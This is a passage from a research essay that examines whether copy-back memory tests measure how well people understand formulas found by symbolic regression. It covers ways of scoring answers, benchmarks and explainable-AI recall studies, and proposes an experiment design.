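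The benefit of parentheses depended on where the multiplication or division was. According to the study's statistical model, parentheses saved about a second when it came first and 0.2 seconds when it came last, but added about 0.4 seconds when it was in the middle. Each of these comparisons used only eight expressions, with different numbers in each, so some expressions may just have been easier to calculate.

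In a copy-back task, parentheses could make the formula easier to read but also give people more to write down. This would complicate comparisons with tests of use, in which the formula stays in view. Adding parentheses around x·y might slightly improve results on a test of use and worsen results on a copying test, even though the function is the same.

The order of the terms can also affect how people read a formula. Bye and colleagues studied 837 American middle-school students playing an online mathematics game. The students were more than three times as likely to start with the wrong operation in problems like 8+4×4×8, where the leftmost operation should not be done first, as in problems like 3×7+7+3. By the same logic, people might find x·z+t easier to read than t+(x·z), the version used in the 2012 experiment.

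None of this research directly compares slashes with stacked fractions. Moseler, Wolz and Diehl, in *Visual Breakpoint Debugging for Sum and Product Formulae*, argue that a stacked fraction makes it easier to see which symbols belong together than a slash does, as in (a+b)/(9*x). Their tool displays program code in mathematical notation, but they acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test whether this helps people understand the code.

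A copy-back experiment could easily test whether people remember a formula better when its division is displayed as a fraction. Half the participants would see ((x·y)−z)/(t−u) and half would see the same formula as a fraction, and the groups would swap layouts for the next formula. Participants could answer in either layout, as long as their answer meant the same thing as the formula shown. If many more people succeeded with the fraction, the 2012 scores would underestimate how well people can remember division in the form they usually see.

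### Writing, typing and speaking

Icke and Rosenberg were probably right to use a tablet pen. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Input for Entering Mathematical Equations on the Computer*, by Anthony, Yang and Koedinger, 48 students entered equations of 10 to 18 characters using Microsoft Equation Editor, handwriting, speech, or handwriting and speech together. They were slowest and made the most errors with the equation editor. Symbols that aren't on a keyboard, such as √, slowed them down far more in the editor than with the other methods.

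People made errors on 58% of the equations they entered with the editor and 34% of those they spoke. One person took 209 seconds to enter a single equation in the editor and still got it wrong. But 33 of the 48 people had never used this editor, so people who regularly type formulas might do much better.

Anthony and colleagues also counted an error whenever someone corrected their own mistake, so many of the final equations must have been right. Their participants weren't working from memory. In a copy-back task, people can forget the rest of a formula while they look for a symbol in a menu, so a slow input method could make the formula seem harder to remember, especially if it contains roots or exponents. Typing errors could also be mistaken for failures of memory, as may have happened in de Groot's online experiment with Java.

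The effect of the display can also depend on the input method. A person using an ordinary keyboard can type ((x·y)−z)/(t−u) almost exactly as it appears, but would have to convert a stacked fraction to one line and add the parentheses. A person using a pen can rewrite the slash formula as a stacked fraction, which needs no parentheses.

Speech avoids typing but can lose the grouping. Anthony and colleagues give the example of "x plus 3 over 5", which could mean (x+3)/5 or x+(3/5). The same thing could happen to someone silently repeating a formula to remember it. "xy minus z over t minus u" could turn back into (xy−z)/(t−u) or xy−z/(t−u). If x = 3, y = 4, z = 2, t = 6 and u = 1, the first gives 2 and the second gives 11.6. A reader could remember every word correctly and still write the wrong formula. (Blind readers who depend on speech have the further problem that a few symbols can become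 a very long string of words, as *Evaluating Cognitive Complexity of Algebraic Equations* (2021) points out.)

### Marking the same answers in different ways

Suppose the formula is t/(u·(x+y)), which has 11 symbols. One person writes t/((x+y)·u), which has the same meaning because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Another leaves out one pair of parentheses and writes t/u·(x+y). This means "divide t by u, then multiply by x+y", which moves x+y from the bottom of the fraction to the top. A third person gets one letter wrong and writes t/(u·(x+z)).

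The table scores these answers by exact match, by the fewest symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct each one, and by mathematical equivalence. It also gives each answer's output when t = 12, u = 2, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 4.

| Answer | Exact match | Symbols changed | Equivalent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t/(u·(x+y)) | Right | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| t/((x+y)·u) | Wrong | 4 | Yes | 2 |
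| t/u·(x+y) | Wrong | 2 | No | 18 |
| t/(u·(x+z)) | Wrong | 1 | No | 1.2 |

Exact-match scoring rewards people for remembering the formula as it appeared. It penalizes a harmless change of order as heavily as missing parentheses.

Counting changed symbols gives credit for remembering most of the formula, which is useful for long formulas that few people reproduce perfectly. But it gives the worst score to t/((x+y)·u), the only one of the three altered answers that is mathematically correct, because moving "u" and its multiplication sign takes two deletions and two insertions. Leaving out a pair of parentheses, as in t/u·(x+y), counts as only two changes, though it makes the output nine times too large. If the count included only letters, numbers and operators, that answer would have no errors.

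Equivalence scoring gives credit for answers that compute the same thing as the original formula. It accepts t/((x+y)·u) and rejects the other two, but gives no credit for an answer that is right except for one letter. It can also accept a simplification, such as log(y)−log(t) for the sum of four logarithms, if the researcher has decided to consider only positive values of x.

Formulas that aren't equivalent can agree for some values. For example, t/(u·(x+y)) and t/u·(x+y) give the same output whenever x+y = 1. To check equivalence, researchers can compare outputs for several sets of values rather than one, or use algebra software to check whether the difference between the two formulas simplifies to zero.

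An equivalent answer may show understanding, since recognising equivalent expressions can be difficult. Bye and colleagues report that in a 2022 national test, only 6% of American eighth-graders could identify which three of five expressions were equivalent to (2x−4)/2−(2−x). But someone who writes y+x instead of x+y may just have forgotten the order and been lucky that it didn't matter.

This kind of luck would help much more with some formulas than with others. The products in (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z) can be ordered in 120 ways, and each product can be written in two ways, which gives 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 correct versions before counting any other changes. The difference of two fractions, ((t·x)/u)−((y−z)/x), has only two versions of this kind, because only t and x can change places. Two people copied each formula correctly in 2012, but equivalence scoring could make the sum look considerably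 easier than the difference.

A compromise is to give credit for each part of the expression tree that a person reproduces, ignoring order where it doesn't matter. The formula t/(u·(x+y)) has three such parts: x+y, u·(x+y) and the whole formula. Someone who writes t/((x+y)·u) gets all three, and someone who writes t/u·(x+y) gets only x+y. But t/(u·(x+z)) gets none, because the wrong letter appears in all three parts. Researchers who want to give credit for that answer would also need to count symbols.

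Icke and Rosenberg don't say how they marked reordered terms, omitted parentheses that weren't needed, or a slash rewritten as a fraction. They can't have required identical symbols in every case, since the sample answers they print for 2·log(z)+√x appear to show people writing the multiplication with a star, a cross or no symbol.

If the saved images of the answers still exist, someone could mark all 500 again under each rule and see whether the formulas keep the same order.

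## What a copy-back score can say about an explanation of a learned model

A symbolic regression program may try thousands of formulas in one run, too many to test each one on 20 people. To account for human readers, it needs an equation that predicts their response from features such as a formula's size and depth, and it must weigh that prediction against how well the formula fits the data.

### Adding difficulty to the search

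One way is to add a penalty to the error. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, give the usual form, in which the program looks for the formula with the lowest value of

average error + λ × complexity

The user sets the weight λ. A predicted human rating could replace the usual count of terms or operators. Alternatively, the program can keep the two scores separate and discard a formula only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. The user then chooses from the remaining formulas.

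Icke and Rosenberg suggested both methods for choosing scatterplots. The 20 people who copied formulas also rated 40 plots from 0 (very good) to 1 (very bad), and an equation combining six automatic measures accounted for 86% of the variation in the median ratings. A program could therefore predict ratings for a plot and for the formula on its axis, then combine them.

Suppose two plots of the wine data have the same vertical axis but different formulas on the horizontal axis. The formulas and plot ratings are invented, but the difficulty ratings come from the 2012 equation. Lower totals are better.

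| Horizontal axis | Plot rating | Difficulty | Total with weight 0.2 | Total with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u+(x·y) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| ((t·y)−x)/(z−u) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The fraction wins at a weight of 0.2 and the sum at 0.5, with the switch at about 0.41. The user can't determine from the experiment which weight is right. A program that kept the scores separate would keep both formulas, since one gives a better plot and the other is easier.

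The program's choice of formula also depends on which human measure it uses. In 2012, one person out of 20 failed to copy t+(x·z), which has the same shape as the sum, and nine failed to copy ((x·y)−z)/(t−u), which has the same shape as the fraction. If the program used these failure rates (0.05 and 0.45) instead of predicted ratings, its choice would switch at a weight of 0.25. At weights between 0.25 and 0.41, it would choose the fraction if it used ratings and the sum if it used failure rates.

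A search can also exploit flaws in the equation. Changing u+(x·y) to t+u+(x·y) gives the reader another letter to remember, but it lowers the difficulty predicted by the 2012 equation from 0.20 to 0.16. This assumes that t counts as a separate block, as x seems to in x/(y−1), and that the tree stays three levels deep. The two extra nodes add 0.18 and the smaller average block size adds 0.03, but the extra block subtracts 0.26. This hardly matters when the equation describes 25 formulas that people wrote by hand, but a program that compares thousands of formulas and keeps those with the lowest scores could select ones with many useless terms.

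### Reading a formula, knowing its variables and checking it

Someone who wants to rely on a learned formula must take in the expression, know what its variables mean, and check whether it matches the data or the model it is supposed to explain. Copy-back tests only whether they can take in the expression. The 2012 formulas had no subject and no data behind them, so nobody could have said what a formula was about or whether it was true.

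A formula reported by Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, shows why this matters. They gave symbolic regression programs six of Kepler's data points on the planets. Of the formulas with the best trade-offs between accuracy and size, the one closest to Kepler's law was

1.98·tanh(0.66·a−0.56)+0.78

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. This formula has ten nodes, and its R² rounds to 1.00. Some people could probably copy it after ten seconds, since participants in 2012 succeeded on 45% of their attempts at ten-node formulas.

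A perfect copy of the tanh formula wouldn't show whether a reader understands what it predicts or where it fails. To understand its predictions, a reader must know that a is a planet's distance from the Sun and that Aldeia and colleagues standardised the data, so a = 1 means one standard deviation above the average distance. The formula also differs from Kepler's law, in which a planet's period is proportional to its distance raised to the power 1.5 and so keeps growing with distance. The tanh formula levels off, so it would go badly wrong for a planet much farther out.

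Sometimes a formula approximates a black-box model, which is too complicated to read directly. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. A simple explanation might be that each bathroom adds $17,000, but in larger houses the model adds another $51,000 per bathroom. A person could remember the $17,000 and apply it correctly but still be wrong about how the model prices a large house.

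A more faithful explanation often contains more to remember. If four factors explain all the houses, explaining them in two groups could require eight. Bo and colleagues try to reduce this load by teaching the factors for typical houses first and then only what changes for the others. A program that chose explanations by copying scores alone would tend to pick the single set of four factors, even if that set misrepresented the model.

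### Recall tests of charts and spoken explanations

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tested people's memory of charts that explained house prices. One version showed a linear model, with a marker for each feature's multiplier. Another used a grid of line graphs to show a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The third, also called COGAM, mixed curves and multipliers.

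Each person saw one version and could study it for as long as they liked, knowing that it would disappear. Then, from memory, they redrew curves and reset multipliers for up to four features. Abdul and colleagues turned each person's answers into a model and compared its predictions with the original's, so a slightly misplaced curve still earned credit. Later, with the explanation back on the screen, people said how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

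People reproduced the grid of line graphs worst but answered questions about price changes most accurately with it. They reproduced the linear version much better but answered least accurately with it. So the explanations people reproduce better can be the ones they use less accurately, at least when the explanations are charts.

Arithmetic probably accounts for some of this reversal. People can read a change directly off a line graph, but they have to multiply when they use the linear version, and one participant complained about having to do much of the maths. Study time was unlimited, so the results might differ in a timed task. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey passed its chart-reading test, so the findings apply to people who read charts well. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which version people found easiest to understand.

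People recognized charts much more easily than they redrew them. When they saw a chart without its label and had to name the feature, they averaged 3.16 correct answers out of four, with no reliable difference between versions. People who fail to reproduce an explanation may therefore still remember much of it.

Abdul and colleagues also defined a score that compares what a person remembers with actual house prices. Someone who perfectly remembered an inaccurate explanation would score well against the explanation but badly against the prices. Researchers could do the same with formulas by calculating how well each person's written copy fits the original data.

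In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), Richter, Schütze and colleagues tested how well people remembered a spoken explanation. A virtual agent estimated how willing each of 24 students was to take risks, and explained how their answers to ten questions had affected the estimate. The students then named the features they remembered and said whether each had raised or lowered the estimate. Richter and colleagues call the naming "retention" and use the second task to measure understanding, but both tasks depend on remembering what the agent said.

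A programming error shows the problem with that measure. The agent gave most of the students a wrong explanation for one feature. Before the session, Richter and colleagues had asked some students to recall a frightening event and others a happy one. In the fear group, 80% later gave the answer that agreed with the agent's explanation of this feature, compared with 44% in the happy group. The measure treats agreement with a wrong explanation as understanding. (There were only 15 students in one group and nine in the other, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance.)

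### What benchmarks measure in 2025 and 2026

Symbolic regression benchmarks rarely involve human readers. Aldeia and colleagues updated SRBench, a widely used benchmark, to compare 25 methods on 24 datasets, running each method 30 times on each dataset. They measured accuracy on held-out data, the number of nodes in each formula, and energy use, but they didn't test whether people could understand the formulas. No method did best on every dataset.

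Researchers count nodes in different ways. Aldeia and colleagues make only trivial simplifications before counting, because the software that simplifies formulas is unreliable and sometimes makes them longer. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts nodes after simplification. The formula x·(y+1)−x·y has nine nodes as written but only one after simplification, since it equals x. The 2022 competition described in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* also simplified first, then took the rounded logarithm of the count so that formulas of similar size would tie.

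ERBench tests whether a program can recover the known formula that generated the data, allowing for an added or multiplied constant. Kahlmeyer and colleagues prefer this to accuracy because two different formulas can fit almost equally well. For example, x² and x²+log(x) look the same in noisy data with large values of x, although the extra term could matter to a scientist. Recovery is a good test of whether a program finds the right formula, but not of whether anyone can read it.

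The main exception is SRBench++, in which a disease expert rated her trust in the models. Outside the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers which formulas they preferred.

The number of volunteers needed for copy-back tests helps explain why benchmarks rely on node counts. If each of the 25 methods supplied one formula for each of the 24 datasets, there would be 600 formulas. Having 20 people copy each one would take 12,000 trials, or 480 people doing 25 trials each, and every new method would need more volunteers. An equation that predicts copy-back scores would take far less work, but developers could tune their programs to it. Aldeia cites a warning by Radwan and colleagues that benchmarks become less useful when people optimise for them instead of for scientific value.

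### How to find out whether copying predicts use

Before putting copying scores into a search or a benchmark, researchers should check whether the formulas people copy well are also the ones they can use. This requires the same people to do both tasks with the same formulas.

Suppose 80 people take part, half of whom use mathematics at work, and the researchers write 50 formulas. Each person sees 40 of the formulas intact and the other ten scrambled. The researchers rotate which ten are scrambled, so that 64 people see each formula intact and 16 see it scrambled. Of the 64, half see its divisions written as stacked fractions and half see them written with slashes.

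The formulas should be neither too easy nor too hard, and each size should include both flat and deeply nested ones. In the 2012 set, size and depth correlated at 0.71, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

The study would have three parts:

- A memory-span test, in which people repeat lists of digits. Abdul and colleagues started with three digits and went up to nine.
- A copy-back task. The formula disappears after ten seconds, then the person rates its difficulty and writes it down. Since rating could disrupt memory, the rating scale should appear on only a random half of the trials.
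- A test of use, with the formula in view. People calculate an output and answer a question about behaviour, such as what happens to x/(y−1) as y approaches 1 from above.

Half the participants should do the copying first and the other half the test of use, with at least a week between the two tasks. Otherwise, practice with a formula in one task could improve everyone's results in the other.

Feitelson lists many pitfalls in experiments on program code that apply here. For example, people can work out what a program prints by following it one instruction at a time, without understanding its purpose. The researchers should therefore analyse questions about a formula's output separately from questions about its behaviour. He also warns that people may fail to recall code because it breaks conventions, even if it isn't hard to understand. The researchers should therefore include some short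 formulas written in an unusual way, such as −1+y instead of y−1.

The first few trials are often slow because people are still learning what to do, so the analysis should leave them out. The order of the rest should be random. Feitelson also notes that discouraged people may drop out, leaving only the more successful ones to answer the last questions.

A test of layout needs formulas for which layout matters. Feitelson describes a 1983 study in which indentation had some effect on how well people understood a 102-line program. A later study found no effect, but it used 17-line functions and asked people what the functions would print. Comparing slashes with stacked fractions would likewise show little if most of the formulas contained no division.

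### A model of who copies what

The researchers could analyse the copies of intact formulas with this equation:

logit P(correct) = a + b·size + c·structure + d·layout + e·span + person effect + formula effect

P(correct) is the probability that a particular person copies a particular formula correctly. The logit is the natural logarithm of P/(1−P). It is 0 when the probability is 50%, about 2 when it is 88% and about −2 when it is 12%. Using the logit keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, however large the formula is.

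- a is the starting point. If the researchers measure size from nine nodes, depth from four levels and span from six digits, a applies to an average person copying a typical formula of that size and depth with slashes.
- b is the effect of one more node, and should be negative.
- c is the effect of structure at a given size, such as one more level of depth.
- d is the effect of stacked fractions compared with slashes.
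- e is the effect of remembering one more digit in the span test.
- The person effect covers whatever else makes someone better or worse at copying, such as skill at algebra or motivation.
- The formula effect covers whatever else makes a formula easier or harder, such as a familiar pattern.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 0.5, b = −0.4, c = −0.5, d = 0.6 and e = 0.3. For a formula with 11 nodes and five levels, written with slashes, and a person with a span of seven digits, the logit is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.5, or a 38% chance of a correct copy if the person and formula effects are both zero. A stacked fraction would raise the chance to 52%. For someone with a person effect of 1, the chance with slashes would be 62%.

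This equation assumes that an extra node has the same effect on everyone's logit. The researchers should check this by adding terms that let the effects of size and structure vary from person to person. If those terms are large, a formula's copying score will depend heavily on who reads it, and a search program would need a different score for each audience.

### Results that would support or undermine the test

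The equation describes copying, so the researchers would need a second analysis to connect copying with understanding. They could fit the same equation to the answers in the test of use and add a term for whether the person had copied that formula correctly. If people who copied a formula correctly answered 80% of the questions about it correctly, while people with the same span and background who failed to copy it answered 60%, that would support copy-back as a sign of understanding. If both groups answered 70% correctly, copy-back would be a poor way to find out who understands a formula.

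The scrambled versions, scored with partial credit, would help explain any link between copying and the test of use. If the people who did best on that test had a much larger lead over others in copying intact formulas than in copying scrambled ones, the link would probably come from knowledge of structure and not just better memory.

If span strongly affected copying but had little effect on use, copying scores would partly reflect a limit that doesn't matter to someone with the formula in front of them. If stacked fractions greatly improved copying but not use, a search program that relied on copying scores from slash displays would reject useful formulas because of how the researchers displayed them.

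For a search program, the most important comparison is with node count. The researchers could predict how well people use each formula from size alone, then from size and copying score together, and test both predictions on formulas they had left out. Size alone predicted correct copies very well in 2012, so copying may not add much. If it adds nothing, the program might as well count nodes. And if the ratings people gave before writing predict use as well as the copies do, asking for ratings would be easier.

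Even good results from this study would apply only to expressions made of bare letters. A follow-up could give the variables real names and recruit people who know the subject, such as doctors for a formula about blood pressure. Half of the participants should still see letters, because names don't always help. In an experiment Feitelson describes, the original variable names made no significant difference to how long people took on three of six real functions from program libraries. Several people made mistakes, and all of them were working with the original names. The follow-up should also include some formulas that contradict the data. After copying each formula and seeing its predictions plotted against the measurements, participants should be asked whether they would trust it.
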